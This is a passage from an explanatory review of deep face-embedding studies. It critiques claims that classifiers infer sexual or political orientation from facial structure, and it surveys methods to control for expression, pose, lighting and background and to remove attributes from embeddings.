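The critics then built a classifier from the survey answers. Given a straight woman and a lesbian, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. If a share $p$ of straight women and a share $q$ of lesbians wear eyeshadow, this rule is right with probability

$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]=\tfrac12+\frac{p-q}{2} .$$

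Guessing whether a woman was lesbian or straight from her eyeshadow use alone was right 63% of the time, which implies that eyeshadow use differed by about 26 percentage points between the two groups. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and glasses, raised the accuracy to 70%, almost equal to the 71% that Wang and Kosinski reported for women from one picture.

This comparison shows that a few facts about presentation are enough to match the classifier's accuracy for women, but not that the classifier used those facts. The survey asked about general habits, and a woman who sometimes wears eyeshadow may not be wearing it in her profile picture. The critics also gave no similar score for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski's classifier was more accurate.

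Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that camera angle explained the apparent differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and it shows more of the nostrils. The nostrils were more visible in the average straight man's face than in the average gay man's, and the reverse was true for women. They inferred that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below and straight women from above.

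Leuner measured head angles with Face++ and found only weak correlations with sexual orientation. The correlation for upward or downward tilt was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. The strongest correlation, 0.16, was for sideways tilt in men. If the angles follow a bell curve and the two groups are equally large, a correlation of 0.16 would let a classifier assign about 56% of men to the right group. That is too little to explain most of the results, but Leuner's summary that head pose is "not correlated" with sexual orientation is too strong. Leuner also tested each angle separately, so a combination of angles could carry more information.

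The critics had more direct evidence that VGG-Face retains information about expression and head angle. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained classifiers on its output. One distinguished happy from neutral faces 92% of the time, and another identified faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 test pictures. Wiles and colleagues also found expression and, less precisely, head angle when they probed the same network. Wang and Kosinski had chosen VGG-Face because they expected it to discard such features. These results show that they were wrong about the network, but not which features their own classifier used.

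### Blurred and masked pictures

To test how well sexual orientation could be predicted without facial detail, Leuner shrank each picture to a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares. A logistic regression given only the colours, as 75 numbers, scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Leuner's version of Wang and Kosinski's method, which used VGG-Face, scored 68% and 77% on the same 20,910 pictures.

Leuner called these scores AUCs but computed them from yes-or-no predictions rather than from the full ranking of pictures. With only one threshold, an AUC equals balanced accuracy. A true AUC would probably be higher, so the 68% can't be compared directly with Wang and Kosinski's 0.81. The blurred and full pictures can still be compared with each other because Leuner scored both the same way.

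The colours may reflect the websites more than the people. Leuner downloaded all the pictures of straight people from one site, but about 90% of the gay men's pictures and 93% of the lesbians' pictures from two others, one for gay men and one for lesbians. If those sites compressed pictures differently or had more users in certain countries, a classifier could learn to recognise the site. This could have raised the scores of all Leuner's models, including the one based on VGG-Face.

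Dawei Wang's doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), avoided this problem by using a single American dating site. Wang, who is not the Yilun Wang of the original study, collected 10,162 pictures of 5,124 men and 21,600 pictures of 10,340 women. The gay and straight groups matched in size, age and number of pictures, and no one's pictures appeared in both the training and test data. The method was otherwise the same as in the original study.

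Dawei Wang then covered the centre of every picture with larger and larger rectangles, ran the masked pictures through VGG-Face and trained a new classifier for each size. A separate series of tests used blurred pictures. The table shows AUCs after averaging the predictions for each person's pictures.

| Picture given to VGG-Face | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.662 | 0.702 |
| Centre masked, 50% of the area left | 0.602 | 0.620 |
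| Centre masked, 3.3% of the area left | 0.568 | 0.540 |
| Blurred to 16 by 16 pixels | 0.594 | 0.623 |
| Blurred to a single colour | 0.563 | 0.529 |

When only 3.3% of a picture remained, a border about two pixels wide, the AUC stayed above 0.5 for both men and women. This border can contain background, hair or clothing, but hardly any of the face. Even a single average colour was slightly informative.

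Some of that information concerned lighting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness of the face was 0.443 for gay men and 0.426 for straight men. The brightness of the background differed by almost the same amount, at 0.415 and 0.397. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), the journal version of this research, lists brighter pictures among the differences in how gay and straight men presented themselves. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might explain the darker skin of the average straight man, but it wouldn't explain the darker backgrounds in straight men's pictures.

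Expression and glasses also helped predict sexual orientation. Dawei Wang used Face++ to measure twelve attributes, including smiling, other expressions, head angles and glasses. Without VGG-Face, these attributes predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.609 for women and 0.551 for men. Smiling was the most predictive single attribute, with an AUC of 0.576 for women and 0.544 for men.

The dissertation exaggerates the size of the effects in the masked pictures. It converts the women's AUC of 0.620 into a standardised difference of 2.295, and calls such differences "huge". If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC depends on the difference $d$ between their averages, measured in standard deviations, as

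$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUC of 0.620 corresponds to a difference of only 0.43. A difference of 2.295 would require an AUC of about 0.95.

The masked pictures also can't show what the original classifier used, because Dawei Wang trained a new classifier for each mask. Each result measures how much information VGG-Face could extract from the part of the picture left visible. When the whole face is visible, a classifier may give the border little weight.

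Both replications found lower accuracy for men than the original study did. With one picture per person, Dawei Wang's AUC was 0.644 for men and 0.687 for women, compared with Wang and Kosinski's 0.81 and 0.71. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, an anonymous psychologist reports that collaborators reshuffled Wang and Kosinski's shared data, repeated the selection of pictures and got AUCs below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the analysis, and the shared data differed slightly from the original because the researchers had added random noise to protect privacy. This dispute affects the exact figure of 0.81 for men, but not the general finding that dating pictures contain some signal, because the replications used new photographs.

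### Does a signal in the background rule out structure?

A picture can contain several clues at once, so finding one in the background doesn't mean that there is none in the face. Dawei Wang's results leave room for a considerable signal in the part of the picture that the mask covered. Suppose that the covered and uncovered parts supply independent clues, with standardised differences $d_C$ and $d_U$. The best combination of the two has a difference of

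$$d=\sqrt{d_C^2+d_U^2} .$$

For men, the whole picture gives an AUC of 0.662, which corresponds to $d=0.59$. With half the area covered, the AUC is 0.602, which corresponds to $d_U=0.37$. The covered half alone would then have $d_C=0.46$, or an AUC of 0.63. For women, the same calculation gives the covered half an AUC of 0.67.

So most of the signal could still be in the centre of the picture. But the centre contains smiles, glasses, makeup and lighting as well as facial structure, and masking can't separate them. Dawei Wang concluded that structure and presentation probably both contribute, and that dating photographs are unsuitable for studying the role of structure.

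Leuner tested whether the VGG-Face classifier was relying on facial hair or glasses. In one test, half the gay men and half the straight men had facial hair, so its presence gave no clue to orientation. The classifier scored 67%, compared with 68% before. In another, half of each group wore glasses, and the score was again 67%. There were too few straight women with glasses to repeat this test for women. These results make it unlikely that the classifier was mainly detecting beards or glasses in men, but the tests didn't control for the style of beards or frames, or for features such as expression, lighting and hair.

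Leuner also ran the classifiers on six portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves. Each of the three people appeared twice, once styled to look more stereotypically straight and once more stereotypically gay. The pictures in each pair differed in glasses, camera angle, and facial hair or makeup. The VGG-Face classifier gave both pictures of each person the same label.

Three people are too few to establish much, since tossing a coin for each picture would give three matching pairs one time in eight. Leuner put the odds at 1 in 512 by multiplying that chance across three classifiers, one using VGG-Face scores and the others using facial distances and blurred colours. That calculation assumes the classifiers' results are independent, but all three were trained on the same photographs.

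The blurred classifier also gave matching labels for every pair, though its input was only 25 coloured squares. Leuner suggests that similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes may have helped. If so, they could have helped the VGG-Face classifier too. Consistent labels are therefore not evidence that a classifier relies on facial structure. Leuner also compared only the labels, so a change of glasses might have shifted a classifier's score unnoticed if the score stayed on the same side of the threshold.

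Kosinski and Wang offer two further arguments that the dating pictures were not unusually revealing. The first is that their classifier was about as accurate on Facebook pictures. But people choose their own pictures on both sites, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out. In an earlier study of Facebook, people identified gay men correctly about 58% of the time from pictures the men had posted themselves, and 52% of the time from pictures posted by friends. The second is that human judges did no better on the dating pictures than judges in past research did on standardised laboratory photographs. This shows at most that the dating pictures contained few extra clues that people notice. VGG-Face might pick up small differences in brightness or head angle that people overlook.

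### Political orientation in ordinary photographs

Kosinski (2021) next applied the same approach to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, with a far larger sample and a newer network. The pictures came from Facebook and a dating site and showed 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. He cropped the pictures tightly to reduce the role of hair and background. A ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2 turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression predicted whether the person was liberal or conservative.

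The AUC was 0.72 for American users of the dating site and 0.73 for American Facebook users. In pairs of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, it was still 0.68 and 0.71. A classifier trained on one group had an average AUC of 0.68 on the others, so it hadn't merely learned patterns specific to one website.

Kosinski also measured how well some changeable features predicted political orientation among the Facebook users. Head angle had an AUC of 0.58, expression 0.57, and facial hair and glasses 0.51 to 0.52. Together they reached 0.59, far below the classifier's 0.73.

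Part of the gap could come from imprecise measurements. Face++ estimated the head angles and expressions, and its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.72 on average. If errors of this size weakened all the measurements equally, perfect measurements would raise the combined AUC from 0.59 to roughly 0.62, leaving most of the gap unexplained. But Kosinski's list did not include makeup, hairstyle, skin tan, lighting or picture quality. He acknowledged that better measurements of a wider range of changeable features might account for the whole result.

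*Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* raised a similar doubt about whether such classifiers relied on the face itself, because no study at the time had used heat maps to find out which parts of the photographs they used.

The 2021 study therefore supports the claim that profile pictures contain information about political orientation. It doesn't show that liberals and conservatives have different facial structures, and Kosinski didn't say it did.

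### Standardised photographs

To test structure more directly, Kosinski and colleagues photographed 591 people, mostly students, under controlled conditions at a private American university. The participants removed their jewellery and makeup, shaved off any facial hair, tied back their hair and put on identical black T-shirts. They sat upright at a fixed distance from the camera, in front of a plain background, with their faces relaxed. The researchers cropped each picture to show the face from the hairline to the chin, including the ears.

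Another ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2 produced embeddings of 256 numbers. The researchers removed the part of each person's political score that age, sex and ethnicity could predict. They then trained a linear regression on 590 people, predicted the remaining person's score and repeated this for everyone. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation. When they applied a version of the model to ordinary portraits of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was 0.13.

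The highest of the 15 results for human raters was a correlation of 0.21, and it came from only the 145 faces with 11 ratings each. The correlation was 0.16 with 12 ratings, 0.02 with 13, and 0.02 with a single rating for each of the 591 faces. The similarity between the human and computer scores is therefore not strong evidence that people and the network used the same features.

A heat map showed that hair and background had almost no influence on the predictions of political orientation. The important areas were the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Among the 436 white participants, conservatives tended to have slightly larger lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14 after controlling for age and sex.

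These results are much better evidence of a link between politics and the face itself than any study of profile pictures, though the link is weak. A dating photograph might reveal someone's politics through a hat or a beach, but these photographs showed neither. Some changeable features may remain. The researchers checked the chin and compared the ears to confirm that people faced the camera, which could miss a slight upward or downward tilt. A tilt could matter because the heat map highlighted the eyes and eyebrows, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that their apparent shape depends on whether the camera is above or below the face. It could also alter the apparent size of the lower face. The preparations didn't undo eyebrow plucking and shaping. Resting muscle tension around the mouth also differs between people, even when everyone tries to look neutral.

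Kosinski and colleagues list reasons why a real link between the face and political views need not be innate. Diet, sunlight, smoking and years of smiling can change a face, and people may treat someone differently because of their looks. So the finding would not support a biological theory of political views even if no trace of pose or expression remained.

The T-shirts, face wipes and fixed camera ruled out most of the alternative explanations in this study, and the network's supposed invariance contributed little. The same 256 numbers computed from holiday photographs therefore couldn't be interpreted the same way. The study tested a VGGFace2 network with a much shorter embedding than VGG-Face's, so it can't show that VGG-Face's 4,096 scores would give the same result.

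### First impressions and brain scans

Whether extra information in an embedding is a problem depends on what researchers want to conclude. It isn't a problem when they want to know whether a photograph reveals something private, because a profile picture that exposes someone's orientation through clothing and lighting threatens privacy as much as one that exposes it through bone structure. Dawei Wang thinks clues in clothing and lighting are a greater threat, because blurring or covering the face would not remove them. The extra information therefore doesn't weaken the privacy warnings in the studies by Wang and Kosinski and by Kosinski alone, but it does undermine conclusions about faces and hormones.

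The same applies to research on first impressions. In 2019 Connor Parde and colleagues used embeddings from a different face-recognition network to predict how people would rate strangers' personalities from their faces. A smile can make someone seem friendly, whatever their real personality, so a model that uses information about smiling may be picking up what influenced the raters. The extra information would be a problem only if researchers concluded that people judge strangers by the permanent shape of their faces. To support that conclusion, they would need to keep expression and grooming constant.

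Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain region by measuring how much each one's responses differ between every pair of pictures, then correlating the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the network also tend to produce similar responses in the brain region, but it doesn't show which features those responses depend on. If pictures of the same person also share lighting, a brain region that responds only to lighting could correlate quite well with VGG-Face.

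Garlichs and Blank used this method to test whether the brain mainly represents the difference between what it expected and what it saw (the prediction error) or strengthens the features it expected. Participants learned to associate certain scenes with certain computer-generated faces, then saw blends of an expected and an unexpected face. The researchers used VGG-Face to calculate the predictions of each theory, and found evidence of prediction errors in several face-processing regions.

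That conclusion requires only that VGG-Face register the differences between the expected face and the one that appeared, not that it isolate identity. Garlichs and Blank repeated the analysis with a network of the same design trained to recognise objects, and the results again supported prediction errors. In the fusiform face area, the average correlation with the prediction-error model was 0.10 for the object network and 0.04 for VGG-Face. In a region farther forward, which is thought to encode identity, the averages were 0.10 and 0.03.

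The extra information would seriously weaken a different claim, that a brain region represents identity because its activity resembles VGG-Face's output. An object network never trained to tell people apart fitted these regions at least as well. To argue that a region represents identity, researchers would have to show that the resemblance persists when pictures of the same person differ in pose, lighting and expression, while pictures of different people have the same pose, lighting and expression.

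## How can researchers separate facial structure from the rest?

The surest way to isolate facial structure is to photograph everyone the same way, because this removes other differences before the pictures reach the network. Researchers who must use existing photographs can crop them, correct statistically for expression and pose, measure the shape of the face directly or alter the embedding, but none of these methods removes every other difference.

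### Standardising the photograph

In the earlier formula, $\Delta_T$ is the part of the gap between two groups' scores that is not due to facial structure. Photographing everyone with a relaxed face, tied-back hair and the same lighting brings it close to zero.

*Focal Length Affects Depicted Shape and Perception of Facial Images* lists exposure, lens distortion, colour and lighting as factors that alter a portrait. Kosinski and colleagues kept the camera level with the participant's eyes, four and a half feet from the back of the chair. They asked participants to relax their facial muscles while breathing out slowly, and an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person.

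A neutral face can still look emotional. *The Expressive Triad* (Albohn and Adams, 2021) describes an earlier study that used a classifier trained to detect emotions to find structural resemblances to particular expressions in neutral faces. Those resemblances affected people's impressions of character. From a single picture, researchers can't easily tell whether someone's eyebrows are naturally low or slightly tensed. Pictures taken on several days would help, since muscle tension is more likely to change than bone structure.

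Researchers can also train a classifier on standardised pictures and then use it on ordinary ones. Kosinski and colleagues' regression could not learn any difference in how often conservatives and liberals smile, because nobody in its training pictures was smiling. When they applied it to portraits of politicians, its predictions correlated with party at 0.14 among those who smiled and 0.10 among those who didn't. But a smile may still shift such a regression's scores, because it was not trained to ignore smiles.

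The main cost is sample size, because researchers have to photograph every participant themselves.

### Cropping out hair, clothes and background

Researchers often assume that a standard face crop removes everything except the face. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* tested this on 3,288 Danish local election candidates. The researchers cropped and aligned the faces, and converted the photographs to greyscale because Danish parties use red and blue as political colours. They trained a network to tell left-wing from right-wing candidates.

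Heat maps showed that the network relied mainly on the face for women, but also on shirt collars for men. When the team cropped the men's pictures again to only the face, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%. The drop amounts to fewer than 20 of the fewer than 500 men in the test set and could partly be chance, so the heat maps are better evidence that collars mattered.

Researchers can also hide the face and see whether the rest of the picture still predicts the outcome, as it did slightly in Dawei Wang's study of dating photographs. If it doesn't, the background probably doesn't explain the classifier's accuracy, but smiles and makeup still might.

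The mask needs to have the same size and position in every picture. If it follows each person's jaw and hairline, its outline reveals the shape of the face even when the face is hidden. Removing hair pixel by pixel has a similar problem, because the blank area has the shape of the hairstyle. Križaj and colleagues' decoders drew glasses over covered eyes, which suggests that masks can also mislead the network.

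Even a perfect crop leaves expression, head angle, makeup, glasses, beards and the light on the skin.

### Correcting for measured attributes

Researchers can measure those remaining attributes and test whether the embedding still predicts the outcome once a regression includes them. With $z$ for the prediction made from the embedding, the regression might be

$$y=b_0+b_1\,\text{smile}+b_2\,\text{yaw}+b_3\,\text{glasses}+b_4\,\text{brightness}+b_5\,z .$$

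If including $z$ improves predictions for new people, the embedding contains something useful that the other measurements miss.

Kosinski and colleagues tested whether the embedding improved predictions of political orientation based on age, sex and ethnicity. Those three traits alone predicted it with a correlation of 0.23, and adding the score from the embedding raised the correlation to 0.31. The embedding therefore held information beyond the traits as recorded, but the researchers had recorded ethnicity only as white or not white.

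The extra information could come from an attribute that nobody measured rather than from facial structure. Kosinski acknowledged this possibility about his results on profile pictures.

It could also come from an attribute that researchers measured badly. Suppose that an outcome has nothing to do with facial structure but correlates with smiling at $r$, and that the embedding records smiling perfectly. If the researchers' own measure of smiling correlates with real smiling at $c$, the correlation between the embedding and the outcome after correction is

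$$r'=r\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-r^2c^2}} .$$

With $r=0.30$ and $c=0.72$, the correlation falls only to 0.21. A researcher might mistake the remaining correlation for an effect of facial structure, although all of it comes from smiling.

Automatic measurements of expression can be much worse than this. The Danish study used Microsoft's Face API, which an earlier evaluation had found very good at recognising happy and neutral faces, weaker on anger and surprise, and very poor on disgust and fear. So correcting for its disgust scores would remove little of the effect of disgust. The researchers also left 657 men with beards out of this part of the analysis, because beards can interfere with software that detects expressions.

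Correction can also remove too much. If the software rates a man with naturally low eyebrows as angry, correcting for anger removes some of the information about his facial structure.

### Measuring shape directly

Researchers can use distances between points on the face instead of an embedding, as Wang and Kosinski did in one of their tests. A common measure is the facial width-to-height ratio, which is the width of the face at the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper eyelid to the upper lip.

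Expression and pose still affect such measurements. Among the men in the Danish study, the ratio averaged 1.96, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Suppose a man's face is 140 mm wide and the height is 70 mm, which gives a ratio of 2.00. If a smile lifts his upper lip by 5 mm, the ratio rises to 2.15, a change of almost one standard deviation. If his face were flat, turning his head 20 degrees would make it look about 6% narrower and reduce the ratio to 1.88. Real heads are rounded, so the effect would differ.

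*Within-person variability in men's facial width-to-height ratio* (Kramer, 2016) compared how much this ratio varies between pictures of the same person with how much it varies between people. The pictures included film stills of Hollywood actors, photographs that differed only in focal length and camera distance, and posed expressions. Changing only the focal length and distance had a relatively small effect on the ratio, so expression and head angle probably affect it more.

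A three-dimensional face model can correct for pose. The usual kind, a morphable model, starts with an average face $\bar S$ and adds adjustments for identity and expression:

$$S=\bar S+\sum_i \alpha_i U_i+\sum_j \beta_j V_j .$$

Each $U_i$ is a way people's faces differ, such as a wider jaw, and each $V_j$ is a way a face moves, such as a smile. Software adjusts the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values, the head angle and the lighting until the model resembles the photograph. Researchers then keep the $\alpha$ values as a description of facial structure and discard the rest.

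However, the model may be able to explain the same wide mouth either as a smile or as part of the person's lasting face shape. *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) tested three models, two of them built from high-quality scans, and found that identity and expression adjustments could "explain each other surprisingly well". The problem arises even with three-dimensional shapes, so flat pictures aren't the only cause. Statistical assumptions about which identities and expressions are common did not resolve it.

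A simple case shows how this affects the measurements. Suppose there is one identity adjustment and one expression adjustment, each of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. Fitting both by least squares multiplies the random error in the identity value by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}} ,$$

compared with adjustments at right angles. For $c=0.9$, the error is 2.3 times as large. Fitting several pictures of one person together, with the same $\alpha$ values but different $\beta$ values, should reduce the ambiguity. It won't help much if the person smiles in all of them. A scan of a relaxed face avoids most of these problems, but it requires the person to come to a laboratory.

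### Removing attributes from the embedding

The remaining option is to keep the photograph and change the embedding. Most research on this aims to protect privacy by hiding people's sex, age or ethnicity, rather than to isolate facial structure. Hiding sex may remove information about structure, since men's and women's jaws differ. But the same techniques could in principle remove information about expression, such as whether the person is smiling.

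**Variable elimination** deletes the numbers that reveal most about an attribute. In *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019), Terhörst's group trains a large set of decision trees to predict the attribute, ranks the embedding's numbers by their importance to the prediction, deletes the most important ones, and repeats. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021), by Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, reports that this reduced the accuracy of predicting sex from 94.8% to 77.9%, and of predicting age from 68.7% to 50.6%. The equal error rate, at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common, rose from 3.1% to 3.8%.

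Each number in an embedding mixes several attributes, so deleting numbers can't remove one attribute cleanly. *Multi IVE Privacy Enhancement of Multiple Soft Biometrics in Face Embeddings* (2023) extends the method to sex, age and ethnicity together. The extended version can delete principal components, the axes along which embeddings vary most, instead of the original numbers.

**Mutual-information methods** try to reduce everything an embedding reveals about an attribute, rather than its most informative numbers. Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis, in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, left the network alone and altered the photographs. They trained a small network to estimate the mutual information $\hat I$ between the embedding $f(x)$ and the person's sex $y$. They then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers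 the estimate:

$$x^*=x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \hat I(f(x);y)\right) .$$

The change was too small to notice. The table gives results on the ColorFERET and AgeDB datasets for classifiers trained on the altered embeddings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | ColorFERET: sex identified | ColorFERET: equal error rate | AgeDB: sex identified | AgeDB: equal error rate |
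|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 0.8% | 93.4% | 5.1% |
| Altered pictures | 76.5% | 1.2% | 87.0% | 6.0% |
| Variable elimination | 85.1% | 1.7% | 89.9% | 10.9% |
| Multi-IVE | 75.2% | 3.1% | 87.4% | 10.9% |

Altering the pictures harmed recognition least, but sex remained easy to predict. Larger changes to the pixels fooled a classifier trained on unaltered pictures, but classifiers trained on the altered ones identified sex more accurately than before. Rezgui and colleagues suggest that those classifiers had learned to recognise the added noise.

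**Unlearning** changes the network itself. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, researchers attached small classifiers to a network while it learned to recognise people. A classifier for hats and earrings was trained in the usual way, but the training signal it sent back to the network had its sign reversed, so the network changed in ways that made hats and earrings harder to predict. Other classifiers, whose signals kept the normal sign, trained the network to retain attributes of the eyes, mouth and nose.

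| Training | Average accuracy on five face-matching tests |
|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13% |
| Retain eye, mouth and nose attributes | 84.66% |
| The same, and unlearn hats and earrings | 84.74% |
| The same, but unlearn hair instead | 84.04% |

Most of the improvement came from retaining attributes. Unlearning hats and earrings added only 0.08 points, which a different random starting point could plausibly produce. Unlearning hair reduced accuracy by 0.62 points, which suggests that the network had used hair to recognise people. Using only written hair labels, the researchers could also tell whether two pictures showed the same person 79.8% of the time. Labels for hats and earrings alone reached 75.1%, which makes the hair result less striking.

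The resulting embedding is not a measure of facial structure, because the network learned to retain attributes including eyeglasses and lipstick. The paper reports no new probe for hats, earrings or hair after unlearning, so its results don't show how much of that information remained.

**Editing** shifts an embedding along a direction linked to an attribute. SCOUT, the system by Todorov and colleagues, first learns to describe each 512-number embedding with about 32 active features out of a possible 8,192. To find a feature for baldness, it uses CLIP to select 1,024 pictures that best match descriptions of baldness and 1,024 that match them least. It then looks for features that are active much more often in the first group. Each feature has a direction $d$ of length 1 in the original embedding space, and an edit of strength $\alpha$ gives

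$$x'=\frac{x+\alpha d}{\|x+\alpha d\|} .$$

Even strong edits rarely prevented a match. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 100, edits along the most disruptive direction raised the rate of missed matches by at most 0.50 percentage points.

Researchers studying facial structure could use SCOUT to test whether their classifier responds to smiles. They could add SCOUT's smile direction to every embedding and see how much the classifier's scores change. A large change would show that the classifier responds to that direction, though the direction might also carry information about sex. But SCOUT doesn't remove smiles. Todorov and colleagues don't assume that subtracting a direction produces the opposite attribute, and their features only approximate the original embeddings, with average cosine similarities of 0.77 to 0.83.

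### Recovering what a method has removed

When one probe can no longer detect an attribute, another may still detect it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier removal methods on ArcFace embeddings. They trained four kinds of probe on the altered embeddings, tested the probes on new people and reported the best score.

The contrast was greatest for LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier can use. A linear probe's balanced accuracy for sex fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a multilayer probe's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. This could happen if, along some axis, half the men lie at +1, half the men lie at −1, and all the women lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression gives the axis no weight, but a multilayer probe can learn that points far from the centre are men.

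Training a network against a classifier can likewise make information seem to have been removed when it is still there. In one version of Öztürk and colleagues' method, the classifier used during training identified sex correctly no more than 51.8% of the time, but a new probe did so at least 62.2% of the time.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues needed hardly any training to infer sex from protected embeddings. They compared each one with protected embeddings from people whose sex they knew, and looked at the closest matches. This identified sex with up to about 90% accuracy for two protection methods, one of which had reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to about 50%. The attack works because an embedding that remains useful for recognition must keep similar faces close together, and similar faces usually belong to people of the same sex. *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy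 Protection* (2023) reports reconstructing protected embeddings with up to about 98% accuracy, depending on how complex the protection was.

Some of the apparent success of removal also comes from shortening the embeddings. After Multi-IVE deleted 384 of 512 principal components, a classifier could still predict sex with 75.2% accuracy, and the system still found 90.2% of true matches at a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000. Keeping only the 42 leading components, without sex labels, lowered sex prediction further, to 70.7%, and found more true matches, 92.0%.

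Öztürk and colleagues' method came closer to removing sex than most. It reduced the best probe's accuracy to 52.5% or less, but true matches fell from 97.6% to 82.4%. This kind of trade-off is unavoidable for sex, because an embedding that identifies someone perfectly also determines that person's sex. But knowing who someone is doesn't reveal whether they are smiling in a particular picture, so a network could in principle discard smiles without becoming worse at recognition. Öztürk and colleagues tested only sex and ethnicity, so their results don't show how well any of these methods would remove an expression.

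### What a study should report

Before calling its features purely facial, a study should report:

- how the researchers took the photographs, including camera distance and instructions about expression, or whether pictures of different groups came from different sources;
- how well the face alone and the background alone predict the outcome, with the same people in both tests;
- how well expression, pose, glasses and brightness predict the outcome by themselves, how much the embedding adds, and how accurate each measurement is;
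- whether linear, multilayer and nearest-neighbour probes can still detect those attributes in the final features, using people absent from training;
- whether measurements from three-dimensional scans of relaxed faces show the same difference;
- how much a person's score changes between pictures that differ only in expression, head angle, lighting or grooming.

The last check estimates how much of the gap between two groups' average scores each alternative explanation accounts for. Suppose smiling raises a person's score by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and one group smiles in 60% of its pictures and the other in 40%. If smiling affects both groups' scores equally, it contributes 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations, to the gap. If the whole gap is 0.5 standard deviations, smiling accounts for 12% of it. Researchers can repeat the calculation for head angle, glasses and every other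 attribute they can vary.
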